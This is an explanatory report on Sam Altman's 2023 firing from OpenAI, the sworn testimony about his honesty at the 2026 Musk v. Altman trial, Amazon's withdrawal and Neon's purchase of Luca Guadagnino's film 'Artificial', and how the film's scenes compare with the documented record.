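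Farrow and Marantz had obtained internal documents, including Sutskever's memos and, as Tech Brew reported, more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The reporters put the Sutskever dossier at about 70 pages, whereas he said under oath that it was 52. The larger figure may include his memo on Brockman.

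Amodei left OpenAI almost three years before the firing, so if the reporters describe his notes accurately, a senior colleague was recording similar complaints long before Sutskever wrote his memo. Amodei is hardly neutral, though, since he now runs OpenAI's main rival. Tech Brew's summary of the investigation emphasizes safety as well as honesty, and describes Altman as repeatedly giving low priority to safety commitments he had championed in public.

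The reporters had heard that during the five days Altman told Murati his allies were looking for damaging information about her and others involved in his removal. Altman said he did not remember telling her that. The reporters also found that no written report of WilmerHale's investigation had been published, which surprised many employees. Altman said the new directors had received oral briefings about the investigation, but a person involved disputed his account. If WilmerHale's detailed findings were never written down, OpenAI's short summary may be the only version outsiders ever see.

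### Musk v. Altman, April and May 2026

The trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, in late April. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to the nonprofit, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. OpenAI said Musk, who owns xAI, was using the suit to attack a competitor. The firing was legally a side issue, but it let Musk's lawyers draw on former insiders who had called Altman dishonest. Jurors heard the most damaging parts of the board's case because those parts helped Musk. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how his lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's credibility.

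#### Murati

Jurors saw Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May. She said she was concerned that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*, 2026). She also said he was "creating chaos" and at times deceived her and others.

In her most important example, Murati testified that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). This is almost certainly the episode about Kwon's opinion in Sutskever's memo, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, announced by OpenAI in November 2023. Sutskever had known of it only through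 Murati, who was now describing it herself under penalty of perjury.

Yet Murati had campaigned for Altman's return. During the five days he texted her to ask whether things were going in a good or a bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad", an exchange that became a joke online during the trial, as Fortune (2026) reported. At a Bloomberg conference in June, Murati said she acted once she realized that the board's decision could break the company apart, and that OpenAI would probably have collapsed if she had not, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Toner was less generous, testifying that Murati had been watching to see which way the wind was blowing without realizing that she was the wind.

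These accounts are consistent if Murati thought both that Altman was untrustworthy and that OpenAI could not survive without him. So her evidence supports the directors' opinion of Altman but gives little support to their decision to dismiss him as they did.

#### The former directors

McCauley and Toner also gave evidence about Altman's honesty. Futurism reported that McCauley, in her video deposition, described "repeated crisis events stemming from Sam's behavior" and real doubts about whether the directors could trust him. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, former directors and executives testified about his resistance to the board's oversight and his alleged dishonesty with senior managers.

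The complaint about oversight differs slightly from the complaint about lying, because a chief executive can hinder a board's oversight without telling it anything false, by leaving things out or letting directors find out late. "Not consistently candid" also covers that kind of conduct, and Toner's examples of ChatGPT and the startup fund illustrate it.

Sutskever testified on 11 May. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he confirmed the memo's main charges and said he had discussed Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time". He valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. He also connected honesty with safety more directly than he had in the public part of his deposition, saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal" and that creating safe AGI was one such goal.

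#### Altman's answers

Altman testified the next day. Molo began his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman first said, "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes, as Quartz (2026) reported. He called the firing a surprise and an "incredible betrayal", and said the board's only explanation was that he was not forthcoming enough. He said he had put years of his life into OpenAI and was watching it "about to be destroyed".

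Molo then asked Altman about former colleagues' descriptions of him, one by one. Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and said he had not known of some of the specific accusations. He attributed the conflict with the directors to "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." That denial of intent leaves open whether he told people things that were wrong, the point on which Murati's testimony is strongest.

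Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that both Altman's and Musk's trustworthiness and management styles drew criticism during the trial.

#### The outcome

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their advisory verdict did not bind the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", according to Michigan Public (2026).

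The time limits were three years for Musk's claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. The jury also had no reason to decide whether Altman had lied to his board. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Free Press Journal. An appeal would mainly concern when he should have sued, so it is unlikely to settle any questions about the events of November 2023.

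### Distrust or safety?

Distrust of Altman is now well established as the main reason for the vote. The directors gave this reason in their announcement, WilmerHale accepted that they meant it, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, who all lost their board seats, have each described their distrust since. Sutskever's memo is consistent with this explanation, with sections on lying, setting people against each other and retaliation. These accounts contain no demand that Altman delay a particular model or stop selling OpenAI's products.

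However, these witnesses were not fully independent of one another. Murati supplied most of the screenshots that Sutskever gave the directors, and WilmerHale's review and Toner's interviews then covered what the directors believed, so a mistake by Murati could have affected all of these accounts. This is less of a concern for the episode Murati described firsthand in her testimony, and Toner's complaints about ChatGPT and the startup fund did not depend on her. For several other items in the memo, the only public evidence is still one person's account.

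Safety mattered to the directors too, but mostly as a question of whether Altman was honest about it. If Murati is right about the Deployment Safety Board dispute, Altman made a false statement that excused a model from a safety check. The part-time directors could not test OpenAI's models themselves. They depended on Altman and his staff to tell them which checks existed and whether anyone had skipped them, so they could not do their job if they did not believe him. This also reconciles WilmerHale's findings with Hao's account, because the directors could have concluded that Altman was the wrong person to control a more powerful product later without thinking any current product was dangerous.

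Murati and Sutskever say Altman lied, Altman says there were misunderstandings, and no court or published investigation has settled the question. Some of the conduct described in the memo fits either account. For example, an executive who tells two ambitious researchers different things about who will run a project may be deceiving them, or may be avoiding an argument and hoping to sort it out later.

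It is also unclear how much the directors checked between receiving the memo and voting, and whether they would have acted on worries about safety if they had trusted Altman. D'Angelo's reasons are the hardest to reconstruct. He probably asked for the memo, and he voted to fire Altman, but five days later he helped negotiate Altman's return and kept his own board seat.

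## Making the film, Amazon's withdrawal and the sale to Neon

Most of the sworn evidence came too late to shape *Artificial*. Simon Rich's script had been circulating in Hollywood for months by July 2025, and filming was nearly over when Sutskever gave his deposition on 1 October. Guadagnino was editing the film during the trial the following spring, and Amazon MGM Studios, which had financed it, still planned to release it.

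### From script to shoot

Guadagnino took on *Artificial* after DC Studios scrapped *Sgt. Rock*, which he was going to make with Colin Farrell. World of Reel reported that he quickly shot *Artificial* rather than wait. On 9 June 2025, Morris (2025) wrote in *Amazon’s MGM is reportedly making a film about Sam Altman* that Garfield was the leading contender to play Altman but that nobody had signed a deal.

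Warner Bros. and Paramount both passed on the script before Amazon MGM took the project, according to a report by Matt Belloni of Puck, a newsletter company that covers Hollywood, relayed in Ruimy (2025), *‘Artificial’: Luca Guadagnino’s OpenAI Movie Struggled to Find a Studio*. Some executives called the script "dull", but Courtenay Valenti, a senior film executive at Amazon MGM, liked it more and secured the project. David Heyman, the producer of the *Harry Potter* films, was already backing it.

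Rich was a slightly surprising choice for a film about a corporate power struggle, because his best-known screen work was *An American Pickle*, a time-travel comedy with Seth Rogen, and *Man Seeking Woman*, a surreal television series. In the script Belloni described, Musk is comic relief and corporate villain. He worries more about his malfunctioning driverless Tesla than about runaway AI, fails to merge OpenAI into Tesla, withdraws his money and mostly disappears from the story. Amazon MGM therefore knew before filming that it was funding a film that mocked at least one very powerful technology executive.

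Garfield officially joined in mid-July 2025, when rehearsals were due to start in Italy. Cooper Hoffman, Ike Barinholtz and Jason Schwartzman signed on later that month, and most of the supporting cast followed in August. Mark Rylance joined in early September, five weeks after filming began.

Filming began on 30 July in San Francisco, where Guadagnino and Schwartzman worked in public view in Dolores Park. The production then moved to Turin, Italy, and finished in October. Malik Hassan Sayeed was the cinematographer. TheWrap and World of Reel reported a budget of $40 million, which is mid-range for a Hollywood film with this many well-known actors.

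### The test screenings

In April 2026 a private audience saw a cut that ran just under two and a half hours, a little longer than the finished film. Ruimy (2026), in *‘Artificial’ Screens …Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Social Network’ for AI*, described the early word as "mixed-to-positive". Viewers liked the performances and especially Albarn's score, but they disagreed about Garfield's performance, which reportedly starts out fairly grounded and becomes more exaggerated. Barinholtz's Musk struck some as close to sketch comedy. The script was full of insider dialogue and did not always explain the technology.

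Accounts of the wider test screenings conflict. Variety's *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Sam Altman Film ‘Artificial’* reported that there had been several and that they "went down very positively". Two days later, Ruimy (2026) wrote in *A24, Netflix, Warner Bros. and Focus Pass on Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’* that the film had played to test audiences in four cities and had been "a total letdown".

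Neither account gives a score or names anyone who attended. Ruimy's verdict is hard to reconcile with his own April report, and later in the same June article he still calls the reactions mixed. Variety did not identify its sources either, and agents were trying to sell the film that week, so some people who knew about the screenings had a reason to describe them favorably. Most likely, audiences liked the film reasonably well but disagreed about its lead. A studio would not have had to abandon the film over that response, though it could not have counted on a hit.

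### Amazon's investment in OpenAI

On 27 February 2026, while Guadagnino was still editing, Amazon MGM's parent company, Amazon, became one of OpenAI's largest backers. OpenAI (2026) and Amazon announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion and adding the other $35 billion "when certain conditions are met".

As part of the deal, OpenAI also extended its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, by $100 billion over eight years. It agreed to use large quantities of Amazon's own AI chips and to help develop customized models for Amazon's consumer products.

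According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that US companies must file about major events, Amazon had to pay the first $15 billion on 31 March, subject to closing conditions. It could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, and had to buy them if OpenAI reached certain milestones or listed its shares on a US stock market. If neither had happened by the end of 2028, the commitment would lapse. GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works* noted that Amazon had blacked out the milestones in the public copy, and that the commitment would also end if the companies' separate collaboration agreement did.

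Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's quarterly report, which confirms that the company invested the $15 billion in OpenAI in the first quarter. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* cites a 31 July filing in which Amazon disclosed that it invested another $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June.

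| Date | Amazon and OpenAI | *Artificial* |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Microsoft still has first claim on supplying OpenAI's computing | Amazon MGM takes on the film; shooting begins |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up that claim | Shooting ends |
| 27 February 2026 | The companies announce the $50 billion investment | Guadagnino is editing |
| By 31 March 2026 | Amazon pays $15 billion | Editing continues |
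| April to June 2026 | Amazon pays $13.7 billion | Test audiences see the film; Amazon drops it on 18–19 June; Neon buys it on 30 June |
| July 2026 | Amazon pays the last $21.3 billion | Neon has the film |

Amazon dropped the film 16 weeks after the investment deal, not days after it, as some writers have said. By then it had paid between $15 billion and $28.7 billion of the $50 billion it had agreed to invest, although other accounts, including Screen Daily's, said the whole investment had already closed.

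### Amazon drops the film

Amazon MGM originally planned to release *Artificial* in 2026. A few weeks before it gave up the film, it moved the release to early 2027, with a possible premiere at South by Southwest (SXSW), a film, music and technology festival in Austin, Texas.

Puck broke the news of Amazon's withdrawal late on Thursday, 18 June. Amazon had made the decision before the story appeared. According to Variety, other studios had already seen the film that day, and CAA Media Finance, part of the talent agency that represents Guadagnino, was looking for a buyer. Screen Daily reported that Mike Hopkins, who runs both Prime Video and Amazon's film studio, made the decision and told Guadagnino himself.

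On Friday an Amazon spokesperson praised Guadagnino, said that the film "will be better served if it were released by a different studio", and added that Amazon hoped to keep working with him. TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie* printed the full statement, which does not explain why a different studio would be better. *Artificial* would have been Guadagnino's third film with Amazon MGM, after *Challengers* and *After the Hunt*.

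An unnamed source familiar with Amazon's thinking told Belloni that the tone "became significantly darker" than in Rich's script or Guadagnino's pitch. Dark Horizons' *Amazon Dumps Guadagnino’s OpenAI Film* relayed that Hopkins pulled the film after watching a completed cut. TheWrap, however, reported that Amazon denied that the film's subject or tone had anything to do with its withdrawal. Either the denial was misleading or Belloni's source did not speak for the people who made the decision.

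One person who had seen the film told Variety that Altman and Musk were the characters audiences would "like the least". Variety also understood that Amazon had read every early version of the script before Guadagnino joined. It noted that Altman had attended the 2025 wedding of Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder.

The filmmakers seem to have had little warning. The A.V. Club's *Amazon abruptly drops Luca Guadagnino's movie about new "strategic partner" Sam Altman* cites a New York Times report that the team was "shocked", and describes this as hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim to be working closely with them.

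Guadagnino spoke about the affair a week later, on Friday, 26 June, in an interview with Lilli Gruber on the Italian news program *Otto e Mezzo*. When she asked why people saw the film as dangerous, he said he could not say much while the situation was unresolved. Dark Horizons' *Guadagnino Not Surprised By “Artificial” Dump* quotes him as saying that "these are industrial policies that are certainly not new". He compared the case to *The Reagans*, a 2003 miniseries about the former president that CBS canceled after conservatives objected and the cable channel Showtime eventually broadcast.

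The comparison implies that Amazon gave up the film to avoid trouble. Guadagnino went further about the industry in general, telling Gruber that the technology oligarchy "exercises truly radical control", a phrase TheWrap used in the headline of *Luca Guadagnino Speaks Out on ‘Artificial’ Fallout*. But he did not claim to know that the OpenAI deal was the reason Amazon withdrew. The film was still unsold, so he also had good reason to be careful about what he said about Amazon.

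### Did the investment cause the withdrawal?

Many people assumed that Amazon's financial relationship with OpenAI influenced its decision to drop the film. The Next Web's *Amazon has dropped its nearly finished Sam Altman film* noted that Amazon had not said whether it did. No public document or named witness connects the two, so the case for a link is circumstantial.

Some of those circumstances suggest a financial motive. Amazon's stake in Altman's reputation grew enormously between taking on the film and dropping it. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Screen Daily reported that Altman was seeking a valuation of $1 trillion. Amazon would own a large block of those shares. Around the time of the sale, a major shareholder would not want to release a widely advertised film in which, by Ruimy's account, Altman comes across as a "pathological liar".

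The usual reply is correct that Amazon had known all along what the film was about, and the unflattering Musk was already in the script. But this proves less than it seems to, because Amazon could do only limited business with OpenAI when Amazon MGM approved the satire about Altman. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was still closely bound to Microsoft, which had the first right to supply its computing, and OpenAI could not develop products jointly with other companies. According to GeekWire, Microsoft loosened those terms in October 2025, the month filming ended.

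The 16-week gap is a better objection. If the investment alone had settled the matter, Amazon could have dropped the film in February or March. But it let the test screenings go ahead, and as late as May it still seems to have intended to release the film the following year. Something else probably happened in June, and the obvious candidate is that Hopkins reportedly watched the completed cut. The investment could still have played a part, though. Hopkins could have thought the film was too dark to sell many tickets, too hard on a business partner, or both, and he would have made the same decision in each case.

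OpenAI was waiting to receive Amazon's investment, so it could hardly threaten to withhold it, and Amazon had a contract for its OpenAI shares whatever its film studio did. Altman had more leverage over the cloud business and the joint products, where Amazon would need his goodwill for years. Still, none of the sourced accounts describes Altman or OpenAI asking for the film to be stopped. If the investment played a part, the simplest explanation is that an Amazon executive foresaw an awkward conflict and avoided it without being asked.

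Amazon also had ordinary commercial reasons to doubt the film. Critics had panned *After the Hunt*, Guadagnino's previous film for the studio, months earlier. *Artificial* was a dialogue-heavy drama about a corporate boardroom, and studios usually have to spend heavily on advertising to give such a film a wide release. Ruimy argued that Amazon would have kept the film if it had seen any chance of an Oscar.

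Variety's *Netflix, A24 and Focus Pass on Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial,’ Mubi Circles* reported that within days of Amazon's announcement, those three companies and Clockwork, a Warner Bros. label, had looked at the finished film and declined to buy it. Warner had already turned down the script. These refusals make it easier to believe that Amazon had commercial doubts about the film.

But the refusals are weaker evidence than they look, because a buyer had to pay for the film and its marketing, whereas Amazon had already spent the production money and could not recover it by leaving the film unreleased. A film may be a poor purchase for Netflix and still be worth releasing for the studio that made it. The four companies also did not explain their refusals. Netflix and Focus declined to comment to TheWrap, and representatives of Warner and A24 did not immediately respond. Some of them may have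 disliked the film, and others may have had reasons not to annoy large technology companies.

The investment probably made Amazon less willing to take a risk on *Artificial*, but the available evidence doesn't show whether Amazon would have released the film otherwise. The claim that Amazon suppressed the film on OpenAI's behalf goes well beyond what has been reported. Amazon let the filmmakers take it elsewhere, when it could have kept the film unreleased.

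Several kinds of evidence could settle the question:

- Messages between Hopkins and Amazon's corporate leadership from May and June 2026 would show whether anyone raised OpenAI before he decided.
- Records of contacts between OpenAI and Amazon about the film would show whether Altman's company asked for anything.
- The audience scores and the studio's revenue forecasts, if they dated from before the decision, would show whether Amazon expected to lose money.
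- A comparison of the script Amazon approved with the cut Hopkins saw would test the claim that the film had become darker.

The forecasts would probably be the most useful records. If Amazon's own staff expected the film to earn back its marketing costs and Hopkins dropped it anyway, the commercial explanation would look weak. If they expected a heavy loss, the OpenAI deal would hardly be needed to explain the decision. Companies seldom publish such records voluntarily, and the equivalent documents about Altman's firing came out largely because Musk sued.

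### Neon buys the film

By the last week of June, two likely buyers remained, Neon and Mubi. Mubi, a streaming service that also distributes films in cinemas, had previously picked up the horror film *The Substance* after Universal dropped it. That film went on to earn $77.3 million worldwide and a nomination for best picture, according to TheWrap.

Loving (2026), in *Neon in Talks to Rescue Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial'*, reported on 30 June that Neon was close to a deal for the film, less than two weeks after Amazon had let it go. The sale went through the same day. Neon bought the worldwide rights from Amazon MGM, according to the Film-News report *Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI and Sam Altman movie Artificial finds a new home*.

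Amazon avoided the cost of marketing the film by selling it, and presumably recovered some of the production money. The sale is weak evidence of why Hopkins gave the film up, because he did so before he could have known what anyone would pay.

Neon is much smaller than Amazon MGM and has a good record with films that major studios consider difficult. It distributed *Anora*, which earned Borisov his Oscar nomination. Amazon's slot was in early 2027, but Neon chose the autumn festivals and a Christmas release, early enough for the film to compete in the current awards season.

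## The film's story compared with the record

Since the October festivals, critics have disagreed about how accurate *Artificial* is. mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026) quotes The Hollywood Reporter, which called the film "notably faithful, at times dutifully chronological". Wales (2026), in *Artificial LFF review*, warned that the portrayals "may not be accurate" and found the film biased against Altman and in favor of Sutskever. These judgments are compatible because, judging by the reviews, the filmmakers mostly kept real events in order but sometimes gave one person's actions to another, or showed people having worries years before they voiced them in real life.

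An episode is documented if testimony, company documents or sourced reporting support it, and compressed if the filmmakers shortened or merged real events. It is invented if it has no known basis or contradicts the evidence. Some episodes cannot be checked yet because critics have described them too briefly.

The film also covers much more than the five days. Wales, who saw it in London, calls the first half "essentially a potted history of Sutskever's career". Esquire Singapore's *Why a Movie About OpenAI’s Sam Altman Terrified Hollywood* (2026), published three months before the premiere, had placed the whole story in November 2023.

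### Hinton's student, 2003 to 2012

Yorke describes an opening in which Sutskever barges into Hinton's classroom and asks to be his assistant. Hinton dismisses him, but Sutskever returns moments later and draws on the board what Hinton's research has overlooked. *'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI* (Adams, 2026) places the meeting in Hinton's office, where Sutskever barely says hello before erasing the calculations on the chalkboard.

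Hinton has described in interviews how he actually met Sutskever. He heard an urgent knock at his office door, probably on a Sunday, and found Sutskever, then a student, who said he was spending the summer cooking fries and would rather work in Hinton's lab. When Hinton suggested making an appointment, Sutskever asked, "How about now?"

Hinton gave Sutskever a paper on backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. A week later Sutskever came back and said he hadn't understood it. Hinton was disappointed, because the mathematics is basic calculus. But Sutskever had followed the mathematics and didn't understand why Hinton used the results to make simple step-by-step corrections instead of passing them to a proper optimization program. Hinton said he and his colleagues took years to think that question through.

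The film therefore compresses events and invents the duel at the blackboard. Sutskever did turn up unannounced and quickly see something that Hinton had not. But by Hinton's account, Sutskever impressed him by admitting that he was puzzled.

The film marks the following years with captions and, Adams notes, with Sutskever's increasing baldness. It then turns to the sale of the company that Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky formed after winning the 2012 image-recognition contest. Their network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the images, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Krizhevsky wrote most of the code and trained the network on two graphics cards in his bedroom. Both Yorke and ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) name only Hinton and Sutskever as the sellers, so the filmmakers may have left Krizhevsky out.

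The auction is documented in *Genius Makers* (2021), a book by the New York Times reporter Cade Metz. The company had three people and no product, so the bidders were competing to hire its founders. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and the London AI company DeepMind emailed offers in December 2012, while Hinton ran the sale from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. He stopped the bidding at $44 million because he wanted to work at Google.

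Yorke gives the price agreed in the film as $20 million, whereas ScreenAnarchy gives $44 million, the sum reported in real life. Yorke may have misremembered, or may have picked up a figure that a character mentions during the bidding. ScreenAnarchy's critic could also have known the real price from elsewhere, so the price the characters agree on can't yet be checked.

### Google and the founding of OpenAI

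According to The A.V. Club, Hinton holds Sutskever back at Google because he wants the technology shown to be safe first. Adams describes Hinton slightly differently, as insisting that AGI is decades away.

Adams's version is easier to document. Hinton told The New Yorker in 2015 that he did not expect such systems for decades. He also expected governments to use them to terrorize people, but said he carried on because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He became a prominent voice of caution only in 2023, when he left Google and said he no longer believed the danger was 30 to 50 years off. If the film's Hinton is already restraining his student on safety grounds around 2014, the filmmakers have given him his later opinions early, and the first half includes an argument about safety that the two men are not known to have had at the time.

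The executive who cannot see how Google would make money from AI looks invented. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for several hundred million dollars and was already using neural networks for speech recognition and image search. Sutskever worked at Google on a method for translating whole sentences, which helped lead to a new version of Google Translate. The executive would be more believable in a scene set a few years later. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and by 2021 the company had a capable chatbot that it had not released to the public.

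Altman and Musk's efforts to recruit Sutskever are documented in outline. In the summer of 2015 Altman invited him to a dinner at a hotel in Menlo Park, where the guests included Musk, Brockman and Amodei. Brockman then did much of the recruiting. The A.V. Club writes that the film's Sutskever feels underappreciated at Google. The real Sutskever later said that he had turned down offers several times larger than OpenAI's, so other employers did value him.

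The A.V. Club also describes the film's Musk as skeptical. If the character is skeptical of the venture itself, that conflicts with emails OpenAI published in 2024. In November 2015 Musk urged the others to announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

Other emails from Musk's lawsuit help explain why the founders hurried. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. So OpenAI's founders meant to race from the start, and gave safety as their reason.

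Yorke writes that Amodei joins from Google months after OpenAI's founding, and the real Amodei did join in 2016. He later led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. His departure, partly over how OpenAI was handling safety, was the closest precedent for Sutskever's revolt. It would help viewers to see this, but it isn't yet possible to check whether the film shows it.

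### Musk's exit and life at the company

Most of what is known about Musk's departure in the film comes from a draft script that Matt Belloni of Puck read in 2025. Ruimy relayed that in the draft, Musk tries to merge OpenAI into Tesla, fails, and then withdraws his funding. Wales describes Musk in the finished film as an investor who drops in from time to time to check on progress.

The real events happened in a different order. In 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and withheld funding during the negotiations. He did not support attaching OpenAI to Tesla until early 2018, and he left the board that February. The draft compresses these events, keeping the failed merger and the lost money, but it makes Musk look like a rejected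 buyer when he had already been fighting his co-founders for control.

Sutskever played a large part in that fight. In September 2017 he and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email that later became an exhibit in the lawsuit. They told Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI. They told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

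This email is hard to reconcile with the film's Sutskever, whom Adams calls the last person to notice that he has tied himself to power-hungry men. The real Sutskever put his doubts about both men in writing six years before the firing. He stayed anyway, perhaps because he thought he could do more from inside, or because OpenAI was the best place to do his research. A character who saw the problem early and kept working would be more compromised than one who hadn't noticed it, and probably harder to present as the hero.

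The A.V. Club's *Screenplay for Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI movie reportedly features Elon Musk* quotes one of Murati's lines from the draft: "Elon's not so bad, as far as dictators go." The real Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, after Musk had left the board. If the film shows them at the company together, the filmmakers have changed the dates. But she had worked at Tesla and could have formed the opinion there.

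Adams writes that the film's Altman gets the whole company to chant "Feel the AGI!" around campfires and at drinking parties. In reality, Sutskever led the chant. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that he did so at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, and that at a retreat for the company's leaders he burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that did not share human values.

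If Adams remembers the scenes correctly, the filmmakers gave Altman some of Sutskever's odder behavior. The chanting in the film shows Altman as a salesman building a cult around himself, while at the real OpenAI it showed how fervently Sutskever, the chief scientist, believed in the product.

*Sam Altman Can't Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for 'Artificial'* (Strange, 2026) describes two more scenes that depend on Altman's character. These scenes, and some smaller details from Adams's review and the draft script, can be compared with what is known.

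| Detail | Source for the film | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman announces that he is not a scientist | Strange | He studied computer science at Stanford for two years, then founded a startup and became an investor | Documented in substance; the line itself is not yet checkable |
| Altman plays Candy Crush on his phone while his staff ask him to take safety more seriously | Strange | Colleagues accused him of bypassing safety processes, but none is known to have described this scene | Probably invented |
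| Murati's arrival makes her male colleagues giggle and blush | Adams | She came from a company that made hand-tracking sensors; there is no known account of such a reception | Probably invented |
| Musk worries more about his faulty driverless Tesla than about dangerous AI | The A.V. Club, on the draft | He had warned publicly about AI since 2014 and gave its dangers as his reason for funding OpenAI | Invented, if it is still in the film |

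### ChatGPT

Critics have written less about the launch of ChatGPT than about the people around it. Yorke says the film covers the race for a usable model only in "broad strokes". Wales describes engineers who cannot control their AI as it becomes smarter than humans and able to manipulate people. In Wales's description, Altman puts profit before safety, which leads him to clash with Sutskever and Murati.

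ChatGPT had documented control problems. It stated falsehoods confidently, and users found ways around its restrictions within days. But in 2022 it was nowhere near smarter than people overall, and it often failed at simple arithmetic. Researchers were worried about what such systems might become. If the film's characters fear the system they already have, the filmmakers have compressed several years of progress.

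There is also no known confrontation between a reckless Altman and a frightened Sutskever before the launch. OpenAI had been selling access to similar models for months, and ChatGPT added a conversational format and some extra training. Many employees expected it to attract little attention. Hao and Warzel reported that OpenAI hurried partly because of a rumor that Anthropic was preparing its own chatbot. Sutskever told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he had not known whether ChatGPT was any good and had feared people would find it boring.

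Sutskever's alarm grew after the product succeeded. A film can reasonably shorten that process, but if it shows him opposing the launch, that scene is invented.

### The firing and the return

The film leads up to Altman's firing and rehiring, and Wales would have liked to see more of the events of 2023. Those events are documented in enough detail to fill their own film, so a short version has to leave out a lot. The film gets the basic sequence right, with Altman losing his job and getting it back within five days.

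#### Who starts it

In the film, Sutskever seems to lead the revolt against Altman. Bogen writes that Sutskever struggles "almost single-handedly" against the danger. il Giornale's *L’Ia che paura. “Artificial” illumina il suo lato buio* (2026), based partly on interviews with Guadagnino and his cast, also names Sutskever as the person who wanted Altman out.

A version in which Ilya Sutskever acts nearly alone leaves out other people's roles in Altman's removal. Sutskever did want Altman removed, and he wrote the memo and told Altman he was fired. But he needed three more votes, a fellow director had asked him for evidence, and Mira Murati supplied most of the screenshots.

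Wales and The A.V. Club both describe the film's Sutskever as a man who cannot lie. That fits the real Sutskever's reputation for bluntness and makes a good contrast with Altman, but it fits the firing less well. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year while working beside him, and he sent the memo in a disappearing email. Hiding this from Altman was different from lying, but it still took some guile.

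#### The other directors and Murati

It is not yet possible to check whether Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo appear in the film. Wales mentions the board only as a group that does not share Altman's attitude to ethics. Billie Lourd or Zosia Mamet could be playing Toner or McCauley.

The film's portrayal of Murati's part in the crisis can't be checked yet either. Yorke sees her as a skeptic and a voice of reason, but Wales left the film with "no idea" what she or Brockman did at the company. That is a bad sign for the boardroom scenes. If viewers see only a sensible colleague with misgivings, they will miss that her choices, first against Altman and then for his return, did most to decide the outcome.

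#### Why Sutskever changes sides

Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, writes that Sutskever is caught between his fears about AI and his loyalty to the people he has worked alongside. That conflict could explain his reversal, but the description doesn't establish that it does. Wales notices a strong sense of "what have I done?" towards the end and compares it with *Oppenheimer*, but that regret could be about building the technology, firing Altman or both.

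Sutskever signed the staff letter when OpenAI was about to fall apart, and he later testified that destroying the company would not have served its mission. It would be fair for the film to dramatize this as loyalty to his colleagues. Renewed trust in Altman would be an invention, because Sutskever testified that he had since learned nothing that changed his view of Altman.

Gohil thinks the friendship between Altman and Sutskever makes their conflict more interesting than the corporate dispute. There is some evidence of that friendship, since Altman called Sutskever "a dear friend" when Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024. The film could have used Sutskever's broken friendship with Brockman, which is better documented. Sutskever conducted Brockman's wedding and later helped remove him from the board.

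### Caution against speed

Dellinger (2026), in *The Reviews Are In*, says *Artificial* follows Altman, but Wales and Yorke both say the audience sees the story mainly through Sutskever. Guadagnino told il Giornale that the clash between the two men is central to the film. He said that Sutskever discovered the technology and warned of its dangers from the beginning, and that Altman knew Sutskever was right but chose a for-profit company anyway.

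Parts of that description are wrong, and the errors all make Sutskever look better. He was one of several people who made neural networks work, and he depended on ideas that Hinton and others had developed over decades. He did warn about AI in public, for example by saying in the 2019 documentary *iHuman* that it could make dictatorships permanently stable. But he was among the strongest believers in making neural networks bigger as fast as possible, which is how OpenAI got ahead.

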